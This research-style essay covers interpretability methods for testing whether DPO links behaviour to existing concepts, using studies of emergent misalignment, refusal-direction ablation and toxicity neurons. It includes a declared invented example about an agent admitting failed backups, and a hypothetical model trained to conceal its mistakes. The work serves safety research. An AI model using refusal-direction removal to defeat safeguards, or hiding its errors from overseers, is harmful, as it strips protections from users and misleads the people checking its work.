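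An experimenter who finds a shift along some direction should test that direction's effect in the same way. The study also had no sham-trained models, and all its DPO experiments used Qwen3-8B.

A shift may also be limited to the training format. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on correct answers from a mathematics or science benchmark, its position on the axis rose for new questions from the same benchmark but not for a different mathematics benchmark. Similarly, a model could show a large internal shift on new arithmetic chats but none on agent logs.

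### Whether training and held-out cases shift alike

The next measure doesn't require a concept direction. The experimenter averages the shift over the training cases and compares the result with the shift of each held-out case:

$$\text{sim}(x) = \cos\big(\delta(x),\, \bar{\delta}_{\text{train}}\big)$$

A high value means that training moved the held-out case in the same direction as the training cases.

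Zhang and colleagues measured this for emergent misalignment in two Qwen2.5 models with 32 billion parameters, fine-tuned on risky financial advice or insecure code. In a more flexible version of the measurement, they also found the 128 main directions along which the training prompts' shifts varied, then tested how well these directions could reconstruct each test prompt's shift. At the last prompt token, the cosine between the reconstructed and actual shifts was about 0.7 to 0.9. The expected cosine for 128 random directions in a space of 5,120 dimensions is about 0.16.

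They then tested whether activations from before the harmful fine-tuning could predict which test prompts would shift like the training prompts. For each test prompt, they calculated how much of its activation lay along the main directions of variation among the training prompts. At layer 32 of 64, a curve based on this overlap explained 84% of the variation in how well the shifts could be reconstructed, compared with 3% for overlap with random directions. At the last layer, the figures were 26% and 4%. Averaging activations over the whole prompt also gave much weaker results than using the last token at layer 32.

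Part of the relationship between model distance and internal change follows from how networks compute, so it is weaker evidence for model distance as a predictor than it looks. If training changes a layer's weight matrix by $\Delta W$, the layer's output for an input $h$ changes by $\Delta W h$. Two cases with similar inputs will therefore shift in similar ways whatever the model has learned, and sham training would produce this pattern too. The experimenter should check whether the shifts are more similar with the true labels than with sham training, and whether the common shift has a component along the mistake or admission direction.

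Zhang and colleagues also predicted the harmlessness of the answers themselves. They took each test question's activation from before the harmful fine-tuning, projected it onto 150 random directions and squared the results. They fitted a linear model to the fine-tuned model's scores on some questions and tested it on others. It explained between 22% and 52% of the variation, depending on the model, the data and the token position. When they shuffled the scores, it explained none.

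Activations from the pretrained model, which had not learned to follow instructions, worked about as well. The prediction may therefore depend partly on how much room a question leaves for harmful advice, so it needs to be compared with a baseline text classifier fitted to the same scores. The method also needs scores from the fine-tuned model, so it can't predict the result of a training run before it happens. All the activation results come from supervised fine-tuning of one model family.

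### Is DPO a single shift?

Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *D-STEER*, argue that DPO adds nearly the same vector to every activation. They trained Llama-2-7B on two public preference datasets and measured how the final layer's activations shifted on held-out prompts. The cosine between each prompt's shift and the average shift was mostly between 0.92 and 0.96. When they subtracted the average shift from the trained model's activations, it behaved almost like the original model. They conclude that DPO changes a model's behavior rather than its beliefs.

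This conclusion is stronger than the measurements support. The argument starts from the fact that the gap in log probability between two possible next tokens depends linearly on the final activation. But the direction that widens the gap depends on the pair of tokens, so the linear relation doesn't imply a single direction for all prompts. *MetaSteer* adds that for longer responses, the relation is exactly linear only at the first token where the two responses differ.

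The accounts are also hard to distinguish at the final layer. A model that had learned to recognize more cases as mistakes at layer 15 would still have to favor certain tokens at the last layer, which would produce a shift there. Llama-2-7B also had not been trained as a chat assistant before DPO, so learning to write like one could shift its activations in a similar direction on all prompts, whatever else it learned. Sham training on the same responses would help measure this effect.

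*Alignment may be localized* found most of the preference signal in a small group of middle layers. Transferring those layers' activations from an instruction-tuned model into its base model made the base model favor the responses people prefer more strongly. Replacing or randomizing the activations eliminated this effect. A probe should therefore measure shifts at several layers, including the middle layer where the concept direction was clearest before training.

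### Rotation of the concept direction

Training can also change the direction itself. To check, the experimenter recomputes the mistake direction in the trained model from the same prompts and takes its cosine similarity with the original. As in the comparison of case families, splitting the prompts in half shows how much sampling noise lowers the similarity. Suppose the directions from half A and half B have a cosine of 0.86 in the untrained model. If the direction from half A before training and the direction from half B after training have a cosine of 0.85, there is no sign that training rotated the direction. Both directions must come from the same layer and token. In *The Value Axis*, directions from before and after layer 13 were almost at right angles within a single model.

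In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared Llama-3.1-8B with its instruction-tuned version. They found that one direction in the models' activations changed, while another, which separates true statements from false ones, stayed very similar. When tested on the tuned model's activations, a classifier built from the base model's truth direction had an accuracy within four percentage points of one built from the tuned model's own direction on all six test sets.

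The refusal direction, computed from harmful and harmless requests, had changed greatly. The researchers added versions of this direction to the tuned model's activations on harmless requests, or removed them from its activations on harmful ones, and counted refusals. One version came from a model that other developers had fine-tuned from the same base.

| Source of the refusal direction | Refusals of harmless requests after adding it | Refusals of harmful requests after removing it |
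|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0% | 98% |
| The tuned model itself | 100% | 1% |
| The separately fine-tuned model | 98% | 36% |
| The base model | 8% | 95% |

The researchers added each direction at its original length, so the base model's direction might have had little effect because it was short. But removing that direction also had little effect, and removal doesn't depend on length.

The base model refused only 21% of harmful requests, so part of the difference may arise because it had not yet learned to refuse. A direction computed from harmful and harmless requests can reflect both how the model recognizes harm and how it prepares to refuse. If training teaches the model to refuse, this mixed direction will rotate even if the concept of harm stays the same. A probe should therefore measure the rotation of the mistake and admission directions separately. Rotation of the mistake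 direction is better evidence of a changed concept if the untrained model already separated mistakes from successes well.

Training can add new directions even when an existing one stays stable. When Du and colleagues copied activations for factual statements from the base model into the tuned one, the tuned model could almost always use them. Copying from the tuned model into the base model often failed, which suggests that tuning had kept the old representations of facts and added others. The tuned model had gone through several stages of training, so these changes can't be attributed to DPO alone.

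### How strongly the direction affects the output

If training linked an existing concept to a behavior, the concept direction should affect that behavior more than before. To test this, the experimenter adds the same vector to the activations of both models and measures the change in $M$, the log probability of an admission minus that of a silent continuation:

$$G = M(h + c\,u) - M(h)$$

Here $c$ sets the strength of the push. Suppose that adding the mistake direction to logs of successful backups raises $M$ by 0.5 in the untrained model and by 2.0 in the trained one, while the direction has hardly rotated. Training has then barely changed how the model represents a mistake, but that representation now has a stronger effect on whether the model admits one. If $G$ grew just as much in the sham-trained model, the preference labels would not explain the growth. Output patching predicts growth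 only where the cue is present, so the test has to include families without the cue.

The log-probability difference $M$ is a better measure here than the rate of admissions, because $M$ can still rise when a trained model already admits 95% of its mistakes and the rate has almost no room to increase.

Du and colleagues made a related comparison for truth. They added or subtracted the truthfulness direction to make the model label false statements true and true ones false, then measured the fraction of the possible change this achieved, much like a transfer score. Across six sets of statements, the base model's direction scored between 0.61 and 0.83 in the base model and between 0.66 and 0.90 in the tuned model. The tuned model's own direction, tested in the tuned model, scored within 0.04 of the base model's direction on every set. Tuning thus preserved the direction's effect on the answers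 without greatly increasing it.

### How DPO reduces toxicity

Research on toxicity shows how a measured internal change can suggest the wrong explanation. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* found that the toxic weight vectors were still in place after DPO. Each vector belongs to a neuron, which adds it to the activation in proportion to how strongly the neuron fires. After DPO, these neurons fired less in both GPT-2 and Llama 2. In GPT-2, small weight changes in earlier layers had moved the activations out of the region that triggers the neurons.

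The researchers then reversed the effect in GPT-2 by making seven toxic neurons ten times as sensitive to their inputs. The average toxicity score rose from 0.208 to 0.458, about the same as the 0.453 before DPO. In Llama 2, similar changes restored between a third and a half of the lost toxicity.

*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up with one of the original researchers, found that quieting the toxic neurons accounted for only part of DPO's effect in four models. The researchers used activation patching to set only the toxic neurons in each pre-DPO model to their average post-DPO levels. Patching the 256 neurons closest to the toxicity direction reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2, 16.5% in Mistral-7B, 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B.

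The two results are compatible. Making a few neurons ten times as sensitive can restore toxicity even if training reduced toxicity only a little by quieting them. An intervention that reverses a change in behavior therefore doesn't show how training produced that change.

Yang and colleagues found that the rest of the effect came from tiny changes spread across all the neurons. Between 52% and 58% of neurons contributed less to toxicity after DPO, and the others contributed more. Patching all the neurons that contributed less reduced toxicity further than DPO in GPT-2 and Mistral, and nearly as far in the other two models. This test is somewhat biased toward their explanation, because they chose the neurons by how they had changed and left out those that contributed more to toxicity.

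In a stricter test that used no information from the trained model, researchers adjusted the 55% of neurons most aligned with the toxicity direction or its opposite. They made the neurons that promote toxicity fire 1% less strongly and those that counteract it fire 1% more strongly. This reduced toxicity at least as much as DPO did in all four models, but the models' text matched reference passages less closely.

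These results don't fit a narrow form of output patching, in which particular prompt features trigger the new behavior. The patched values were averages over all test prompts, and using the same values for every prompt reproduced much of the effect. The model may have become less toxic on all prompts. That is desirable for toxicity, but a model that admitted mistakes on all prompts would apologize even when it had made none, such as after a successful backup.

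### Removing a direction after training

A shift shows that two things changed together during training. The mistake direction might move only because apologies became more common, or a third feature might drive both. To test whether the trained behavior depends on a direction, the experimenter can remove that direction by subtracting $(h \cdot u)\,u$ from each activation $h$ while the model runs. Du and colleagues did this at every layer and token, which cut the tuned model's refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%.

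In a probe, the experimenter removes the mistake direction from the trained model and tests it on wrong multiplication answers and failed backups. If training linked admissions to the concept of a mistake, the model should admit errors less often in both kinds of test. If it instead admits errors whenever it sees arithmetic, it should keep doing so in chats that contain arithmetic. The experimenter also removes a random direction to measure how much any such intervention disrupts the model, and uses unrelated tasks to check whether it can still write competently.

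When removing a direction has no effect, the model may have other ways to represent the same concept. In the separately fine-tuned model, adding its own refusal direction made it refuse every harmless request. Removing that direction cut refusals of harmful requests only from 99% to 79%, so most of those refusals did not depend on it.

It also matters when the experimenter computes the direction. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* started with a Qwen2.5-14B model that gave misaligned answers 18.8% of the time after fine-tuning on bad medical advice. At each of the model's 48 layers, the researchers subtracted the average activation over aligned answers from the average over misaligned ones. Adding the resulting vectors to the original chat model was highly effective at making it misaligned.

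A direction found this way describes the behavior after training and may not match a concept the model had beforehand. It can also fail in models trained on other data, as happened with medical advice and insecure code. Using a direction from the untrained model is a harder test, and success is better evidence that training used something the model already had.

### Blocking a concept during training

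Removing a direction afterwards shows what the finished model depends on. To learn whether training needed the concept to spread the behavior, the experimenter has to block the concept while the model is learning. Casademunt and colleagues (2025) call this approach concept ablation fine-tuning. For the backup example, it would work as follows:

1. Find the mistake direction in the untrained model.
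2. Remove it from the activations at the chosen layers on every training example. The loss then can't fall through changes along that direction at those layers.
3. Train until the model admits new wrong products as often as the ordinary trained model does.
4. Stop removing the direction, and test the model on failed backups.

With DPO, the direction has to be removed from both the model in training and the frozen copy. Otherwise the two would assign different probabilities from the start, and the first updates would partly compensate for the missing direction.

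If the model learns to admit wrong products but no longer reports failed backups, the behavior probably spread through the blocked concept. If it still reports them, the behavior spread some other way, perhaps along a related direction that the experimenter didn't block. If it never learns to admit wrong products, the result doesn't show whether blocking the concept affected how the behavior spreads or only whether the model learns it. Nadaf's experiment on emergent misalignment had this last problem.

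Blocking random directions is again a necessary control. Another control is to block a direction for apologetic tone. If blocking it prevents the spread to failed backups just as well, the behavior may have spread through a style of response instead of a concept of mistakes.

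## Reading behavior and internal measures together, with a worked example

A high transfer score and a shift in the activations are each consistent with several explanations of what preference training did. To tell the explanations apart, an experimenter can write down in advance what each one predicts for behavior, distance and internal change, then check which set of predictions matches the results.

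A fourth possible explanation, besides output patching and the two versions of concept shaping, is that training shifts the model in nearly the same way on every prompt, regardless of content. Such a model reports more failed backups even though the logs share no cue with the training pairs, so its behavior can be mistaken for concept shaping.

Both alternatives to concept shaping are realistic. In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) trained a small adapter that could change a model's behavior only by turning interpretable features up or down. After preference optimization, the adapter relied disproportionately on features for style and formatting, compared with features for concepts such as honesty.

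The clearest evidence for a uniform push comes from supervised fine-tuning. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B through a few added weights at a single layer. In one task, the model learned to pick the risky option in a series of choices and could then identify itself as risk-seeking. They recorded the vectors the added weights contributed at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Almost all of these vectors lay along the same line. A single fixed vector, trained from scratch and added to the activations, worked at least as well as the added weights on most tasks.

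### What the four accounts predict

The table assumes that the model already admits new wrong products in chats, since all four accounts predict this.

| Measure | Surface-cue patch | Shift on all prompts | Behavior linked to an existing concept | Changed concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes near in the model, far on the surface | Little transfer | Transfer | Transfer | Transfer |
| Mistakes far in the model, near on the surface | Transfer | Transfer | Little transfer | Little transfer, unless the concept now covers them |
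| Cases without a mistake | More false admissions where the cue is present, unless the training pairs excluded them | More false admissions everywhere | No change | No change |
| Activation shift beyond sham training | On cases with the cue | Nearly the same on every case | Toward an admission, wherever there is a mistake | Also along the mistake direction, before the response begins |
| Removing the original mistake direction | Little effect | Little effect, unless the push lies along it | Transfer disappears | Transfer shrinks, by less if the direction has rotated |

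A uniform push is harder to detect than the table suggests. Suppose it adds the same amount to the log odds of an admission in every case, enough to raise a rate of 40% to 70%. That amount is

$$\log\frac{0.70}{0.30} - \log\frac{0.40}{0.60} \approx 1.25$$

The same push raises a false-admission rate from 2% to only 7%. An experimenter who compares a 30-point gain on failed backups with a five-point gain on successful ones might conclude that the model responds to failures, even though the push was the same in both cases. The comparison should therefore use log odds, or the log-probability margin between an admission and a silent continuation.

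### When the measures disagree

Sometimes behavior transfers and the mistake direction neither moves nor rotates. Linking predicts this, but it would also happen if the representation had changed somewhere the experimenter didn't look. Laubrock (2026) faced the same choice between explanations for another kind of judgment in *Represented but misread*. Six base models and their post-trained versions classified German texts as written by a person or an AI. Linear probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers didn't, and post-training made the answers worse on average.

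Laubrock located the change with two methods. Model stitching joins the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of another to find how deep in the network the changed weights are. Activation patching replaces one checkpoint's activations with the other's at chosen positions in the prompt. In the two models with a checkpoint from each stage of training, the weights responsible were in the early layers. But from the middle layers onward, the activations at the question and the start of the answer, which come after the text, carried the change. Post-training had mostly changed how the models used their representation of the text.

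For a failed backup, the experimenter can patch the untrained model's activations into the trained one, only at the tokens that give the backup's outcome. If the trained model still reports the failure, training changed how it uses its representation of the event, which favors linking. If it no longer reports the failure, training changed the representation. The patch has to cover several layers because, in one of Laubrock's two models, the text's own activations contributed below the middle layers. In both models the change arose during supervised fine-tuning, so the result doesn't show where DPO acts.

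The opposite combination, internal change without visible transfer, is also common. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026) tracked the shape of the activation cloud during fine-tuning. In three pretrained models, the activations reorganized substantially while refusals of harmful prompts stayed at 2% to 3%, about the noise level. However, next-token probabilities, a finer measure of the outputs, did change. For a probe, the equivalent measure is the margin on held-out cases, which can change before generated text does.

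If the margin hasn't moved either, the internal change may have no role in the behavior. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) used patching to find the components that drive performance on a task. The layers containing them were largely unrelated to the layers that changed most during fine-tuning. The size of a shift is therefore a poor guide to its importance, and the experimenter has to steer along the shifted direction or remove it to find out whether it matters.

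The shift can also have the wrong sign, so that admissions increase while activations move away from the admission direction. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026), changes in concept directions correlated strongly with changes in behavior, but not always with the expected sign. The paper suggests that some extracted directions may encode the absence of a behavior. The experimenter can check for this before training by steering the untrained model, and should flip the direction's sign if adding it makes the model admit fewer mistakes.

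Some disagreements between behavior and internal measures depend on how long the model was trained. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, pretrained small models on an artificial grammar and fine-tuned them on sequences that used only some of its rules. The models soon stopped using the omitted rules in their output. But they still interpreted those rules correctly in a prompt, and their internal representations of the rules began to drift only after orders of magnitude more steps. The time until behavior changed was inversely proportional to the learning rate, and the time until representations changed was inversely proportional to its square. A model pretrained on two languages and fine-tuned on one showed a similar delay.

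If DPO behaves the same way, a short run will look like linking and a very long run will look like a changed concept, regardless of the preference labels. Luo and colleagues attribute the late drift to accumulated noise in the weight updates. A sham run of the same length should drift too, so only a change larger than the sham run's is evidence that the labels altered the concept.

A proposed internal signature may also fail to track behavior. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, alternately fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky and sound financial advice. In the first phase, the added weights changed direction sharply at around step 200, which earlier work had linked to the onset of misalignment. This change didn't recur in later phases, and such signatures didn't consistently accompany misaligned answers. The model seemed to recover after only 40 examples of sound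 advice, but the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones, and most of the rapid recovery disappeared once the researchers matched the lengths. When behavior and internal measures disagree, it makes sense to check the behavior for an unplanned cue, such as answer length, before looking for a deeper explanation.

The measures are hardest to reconcile when transfer follows model distance but persists after the mistake direction is removed. The model may represent mistakes in more than one way, or the families may be close for some other reason. Blocking the direction during training can distinguish these explanations, provided the model still learns to admit wrong products.

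*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) suggests a gentler way to do this, which is to penalize training only when activations drift along a monitored direction by more than a set tolerance. In one experiment, a model given ordinary fine-tuning produced misaligned responses 29.6% of the time. The targeted penalty lowered this rate to 6.5% and left accuracy on the training task at 99.9%. A general penalty for departing from the original model lowered the rate to 3.6%, but accuracy fell by 12.3 percentage points. Because it preserved accuracy, the targeted penalty avoids the problem in Nadaf's experiment, where blocking the shared directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behavior.

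### An invented example

The following experiment and all its numbers are invented. A developer uses DPO to train a chat model on arithmetic chats in which the preferred response admits a multiplication mistake. The training pairs also include chats without a mistake, so that the model can't succeed by always apologizing. Training continues until the model admits 80% of its multiplication mistakes in new chats.

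The probe set has eight families, and every case contains a mistake by the model. Four families look different from the training cases but are close to them on internal measures: a failed backup in a log, a bug in the model's own code, a wrong date in a letter, and a missing row in a summary of finished work. The other four are arithmetic chats that look like the training data but are far from it on internal measures. In these, the assistant gives a correct sum in the wrong currency, a length in the wrong unit, a rounded figure where the user needs an exact one, or the right answer to its misreading of the question.

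| | Near in the model, far on the surface | Far in the model, near on the surface |
|---|---|---|
| Admission rate before training | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Admission rate after training | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Admission rate after sham training | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Transfer score | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Transfer score under sham training | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The score of 0.50 comes from (0.70 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40), and the other scores use the same formula. Sham training accounts for little of the score for the model-near families, which is still 0.48 when measured from the sham-trained model instead of the untrained one. For the surface-near families, the difference between 0.08 and 0.03 is too small to interpret without more runs.

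A surface-cue patch would have produced the reverse pattern, with more transfer to the arithmetic chats. Eight families is a small sample, so the developer checks how easily chance could produce the gap. The individual scores are 0.38, 0.47, 0.55 and 0.60 for the model-near families and 0.02, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 for the others. There are 70 ways to divide eight families into two groups of four, and only the actual division gives a gap this large in this direction, so the one-sided probability is 1/70, about 0.014.

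The averages alone wouldn't support that conclusion. If the model-near scores had been 1.00, 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, their average would still be 0.50, but 12 of the 70 divisions would give a gap at least as large, a probability of 0.17. The result would then depend on two families.

Both groups started at the same admission rate, so an equal increase in log odds would have raised both to 0.70. The surface-near families reached only 0.45. To check whether they had less room to change, the developer instructed the untrained model to report every mistake. It admitted 90% of mistakes in both groups, so this does not explain the gap. In matched cases without a mistake, such as successful backups, training hardly changed the margin between an admission and a silent continuation. Both the gap and the stable margin are evidence against a general push toward admission on all prompts.

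The developer next removes the mistake direction, computed before preference training, from the trained model's activations. The transfer score for the model-near families falls from 0.50 to 0.10, which corresponds to an admission rate of 0.46. This result needs two checks. Removing the direction from the untrained model leaves its admission rate at 0.40, so the fall doesn't come from a general loss of the ability to admit mistakes. Removing a random direction from the trained model leaves the transfer score at 0.48. About 80% of the transfer therefore depends on a direction the model had before preference training. The remaining 0.10 may depend on related directions or on an unplanned cue.

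So far, the results fit both versions of concept shaping. To choose between them, the developer measures the gap between failed and successful backups along the mistake direction. The gap was 2 units before training, and preference training widened it by only 0.05 units more than sham training did. The direction rotated no more than sampling noise would explain. Adding the direction to a log now raises the margin for an admission four times as much as it did before training, and sham training produced no such increase. Preference training most likely linked admissions to the model's existing concept of its own mistakes.

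### Changing the numbers

The verdict depends on each of these measurements. Each row of the table below changes one part of the example and keeps the rest the same unless otherwise noted.

| Changed result | New verdict |
|---|---|
| The model-near families rise to 0.45 and the surface-near ones to 0.70 | Surface-cue patch |
| Both groups rise to 0.70, and the margin rises equally on cases without a mistake | Shift on all prompts |
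| Sham training raises the model-near families to 0.65 | Most of the change doesn't depend on the labels, so it isn't evidence about what the preference taught |
| Removing the mistake direction leaves the score at 0.46 | Transfer follows model distance, but the role of the concept is undecided |
| Training widens the gap between failed and successful backups by 1 unit more than sham training does | Changed concept, possibly together with a new link |

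A change in how much room the cases leave for improvement can overturn the verdict, even if all the admission rates after training stay the same. Suppose that under the instruction to report every mistake, the untrained model admits 95% in the model-near families but only 50% in the surface-near ones, perhaps because it fails to detect that a sum is in the wrong currency. With these rates as the ceilings, the adjusted transfer scores are 0.30/0.55, or 0.55, for the model-near families and 0.05/0.10, or 0.50, for the surface-near ones, so the two groups now look alike.

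The model-near families still show transfer without the cue, so this wouldn't be evidence for a surface-cue patch. But the developer could no longer claim that transfer fades with model distance. The adjusted score for the surface-near families would also be very uncertain, because changing the admission rate by two percentage points would move it by 0.20. The developer would need new surface-near families whose mistakes the model can recognize when asked.

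Sham training is especially important because even good training data can have side effects. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on real answers to chemistry questions from a public forum, using the most upvoted answers in one dataset and the most downvoted in another. Both datasets caused some misalignment on unrelated questions, though the downvoted answers caused more. Without the upvoted set, the researchers would have attributed the whole effect to the bad answers.

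### Would any smooth learner show the same pattern?

As with shifts in activations, transfer to nearby representations need not involve a concept of a mistake, because training on one case tends to change similar cases too. Li and colleagues likewise consider emergent misalignment to be ordinary generalization from the training data, not the adoption of an evil persona.

Much of this objection is correct, and linking is only a slightly stronger claim. Under linking, the model's own features determine where a behavior spreads, and one of those features distinguishes mistakes from successes. Two results in the invented example bear on the second part. First, the model changed its behavior on logs of failed backups but not on logs of successful ones. The two kinds of log differ by perhaps a single line, so they are probably closer to each other than either is to an arithmetic chat, and a learner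 that relied on overall similarity would have changed its behavior on both. Second, removing one direction eliminated most of the transfer, although removing one direction out of thousands usually has little effect on the overall distances between cases. The developer can recompute the distances without that direction to confirm that the families are still close.

Some ways of producing a behavior don't make it fade with distance. Li and colleagues placed eight examples of evil answers in the prompt instead of fine-tuning the model. Across four models, the correlation between distance and evilness averaged +0.43, compared with −0.75 after fine-tuning on insecure code. The pattern therefore reflects the training and not just the test prompts.

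What a model absorbed in pretraining also affects how far a behavior spreads. Askin and colleagues tested this in artificial languages by varying the share of misaligned answers in the pretraining data. They measured how far misaligned answers spread to other tasks and topics, relative to the effect on the trained combination of task and topic. For a hard task, this ratio rose from about 0.20 to 0.37 as that share increased. The researchers suggest that the extra exposure built representations that later training could draw on.

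But smooth generalization can follow a feature other than the intended concept. Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labeled judgments of news texts to a model's fine-tuning data. The model became better at recognizing AI-written newspaper and textbook passages, but in chats it tended to label human messages as AI and AI messages as human. A linear probe fitted to the base model's activations on news texts also reversed the labels in chats. The training had tied the model's answers to a feature that distinguishes AI from human news but has the opposite association in chats. Similarly, in a probe on admitting mistakes, a high correlation with model distance could come from a feature that only happens to accompany mistakes in the families tested. More varied families make this less likely.

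### Broad patches and general solutions

A patch can be broad. The fixed vector in Gemma applied to every text, yet it produced behavior far from the training examples. Transfer to families without the cue is therefore weak evidence for a concept until the experimenter has checked cases without a mistake.

Activations alone can't show whether a model's behavior is selective, because a uniform shift in them can produce selective behavior. Wang and colleagues trained a fixed vector to make Gemma choose risky options only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Although they added the same vector at the last token of every prompt, the model still followed the condition on nearly all new examples of the trained kind. Their preliminary explanation is that the vector changes the last token's attention query, and the new query finds a match only if the trigger is present.

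A constant vector could similarly make the model search its context for its own mistakes, so that it admits failures and stays silent after successes. This would count as linking because the behavior would depend on an existing concept, even though the model's activations would shift almost identically on all prompts. To test for linking, the experimenter can check whether behavior changes in cases without a mistake, and whether the model still responds differently to failures and successes after the mistake direction is removed.

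The direction of the shift can also mislead. In another task, Gemma learned about a city known only by a code name. The learned vector had a very low cosine similarity with the obvious guess, which is the difference between the activations for the real city's name and those for the code name. Training from other random seeds also gave noticeably different vectors. A shift that doesn't line up with an independently computed mistake direction may therefore still act through the same concept.

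A related objection is that broad behavior may be easier to learn. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) studied this using bad medical advice. Training on such advice can teach a model to give bad advice on everything or only on medicine. The researchers had to add a penalty for changing the model's behavior outside medicine to get the narrow version. The general version still reached a lower loss on the medical training data. Zhang and colleagues summarize the result as the general version being more efficient and stable, which is consistent with their own experiments on learning-rate schedules.

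One proposed explanation is that a model with a narrow rule has to recognize when the rule applies, and that mistakes in doing so greatly increase the loss. Suppose the general model gives the bad answer a probability of 0.90 on every medical question. The narrow model gives it 0.95 on 95% of them, but misclassifies the other 5% as non-medical and gives the bad answer a probability of 0.01 there. In supervised fine-tuning, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability. The general model's average loss is therefore 0.105 and the narrow model's is 0.279, even though the narrow model has the lower loss on most questions.

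The same reasoning suggests a weaker pressure under DPO. If a narrow model fails to recognize a case and behaves like its frozen copy, the margin is zero and the loss is 0.69, far less than the 4.61 in the supervised example. Suppose the general model has $\sigma(\text{margin}) = 0.90$ on every pair, and the narrow one has 0.95 on 95% of pairs and 0.5 on the rest. The average losses are then 0.105 for the general model and 0.083 for the narrow one. These probabilities are made up, so the example doesn't show that DPO favors narrow rules. But the result of Soligo and colleagues comes from supervised fine-tuning and may not carry over to DPO.

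For admissions, the rule "admit any mistake" requires the model to recognize a mistake, while "admit mistakes, but only in arithmetic chats" requires it to recognize arithmetic as well. The training pairs fit both rules equally well, but transfer to failed backups could occur because the broader rule is simpler. This is compatible with linking and explains why it might happen, since the broader rule is simpler only for a model that already represents wrong products and failed backups as the same kind of thing.

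### Is the grouping circular?

Model distance is supposed to predict transfer, so the two must not come from the same measurement. This is one reason to measure distance at the last prompt token rather than over the model's own responses, which already reflect how readily the model admits mistakes.

Liu and colleagues used responses but reduced the risk by taking them from generic examples that contained no information about the training or evaluation method. When relating distance to transfer, the experimenter can also include the starting admission rate and the rate under an explicit instruction.

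A second, less obvious circularity arises if the developer in the invented example chose the four model-near families because they lie along the mistake direction, since removing that direction would be especially likely to affect them. The developer can avoid this by dividing the material in advance, using one set of families to measure the distances for choosing the probe set and another to find the direction to remove. The second set plays no part in choosing the probe set or in the final test. If the effect persists, it doesn't depend on the peculiarities of one set of texts.

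Using a different model's activations to define the groups removes the circularity. However, the similarities between values were so alike across the models Liu and colleagues studied that another model's distances might predict transfer almost as well as the model's own. That would show that the grouping isn't an artifact of one model's responses, but not whether the model's own representation was responsible for the transfer.

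### Using a concept and holding a value

Even the clearest result in favor of linking shows only that the model uses a concept of its own mistakes when deciding whether to admit one, not that it values honesty. In the reversed run, the better response conceals the mistake, and a model trained this way also has to recognize its errors to hide them. It could show the same transfer to nearby families, and removing the mistake direction could make it stop hiding its errors.

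Raina and colleagues take the objection further and argue that DPO changes behavior, not beliefs. Part of their case is that subtracting the average shift undoes DPO's effect. But reversibility doesn't distinguish a habit from a value. If a model held a value and encoded it along a direction, subtracting that direction would reverse it just as easily.

A better test would examine what else the training changes. Liu and colleagues take their definition of a value from the psychologist Milton Rokeach, who described values as standards that guide action and are most apparent under challenge. In the backup example, an experimenter could challenge the agent's honesty by giving it a target that it will miss if it reports the failure. The experimenter could also test behavior absent from the training pairs, such as checking that a backup succeeded before reporting on it, or correcting an earlier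 log after discovering an error. A model that has only learned to admit mistakes it recognizes probably would not look for mistakes more often. If the trained model did look for them more often than the sham-trained model, the training would have affected more than the response it rewarded, although a broader learned habit could still explain the result.

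## Whether a result holds for other training runs and later training

A positive result from a held-out concept probe is evidence about one model, trained with one recipe and tested at one moment. In the invented example, preference training most likely linked admissions to the model's existing concept of its own mistakes. Another run of the same recipe might not form that link, and further training on code or mathematics might weaken it. A broader claim requires repeating the test on models from other training runs, on the same model after later training, and on stronger models.

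### Repeating the training run

If a recipe produces the link in a share $p$ of training runs, the chance that $n$ runs all produce it is $p^n$. At the usual 95% confidence level, a single successful run therefore rules out only values of $p$ below 0.05. Five successes out of five rule out values below $0.05^{1/5}$, or 0.55, and ten out of ten rule out values below 0.74.

The size of the effect is just as uncertain. Transfer scores of 0.50, 0.44 and 0.20 from three runs average 0.38, but the 95% confidence interval for the recipe's true average is −0.01 to 0.77. Five runs with the same average and spread would narrow the interval to 0.18 to 0.58.

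A new random seed for DPO changes little more than the order of the pairs. Experimenters can make the repetition stricter by also generating new pairs from the same instructions or starting from a different pretraining run. Pretraining may matter most, since small models of city maps that differed only in their pretraining seed generalized very differently. Most experimenters can't pretrain a language model several times, so they will usually have to compare models from different developers. Similarities between values agreed closely across such models, which is a reason to expect broad patterns of transfer to repeat, though not every individual link.

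### The last stretch of pretraining

Two models can behave alike before preference training and still respond to it differently. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) split a copy of OLMo-2-1B that had been trained on 49 billion tokens into six branches. They trained each branch on another 500 million tokens from a single source, such as general web text, mathematics or safety text. The safety text contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft responses and critiques of them. All six branches then received the same supervised fine-tuning, which taught them to refuse harmful requests, and the same DPO on 60,000 general preference pairs.

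Before DPO, the web branch refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the safety branch 88.2%. DPO lowered the web branch's refusal rate by 32.2 percentage points and the safety branch's by 24.0, averaged over three seeds. Synthetic educational text also reduced the drop somewhat, but mathematical text did not. Reinforcement learning produced a similar difference between the web and safety branches. Both learned to find greatest common divisors about equally well, but the web branch's refusal rate fell by 16.9 points and the safety branch's by 6.1.

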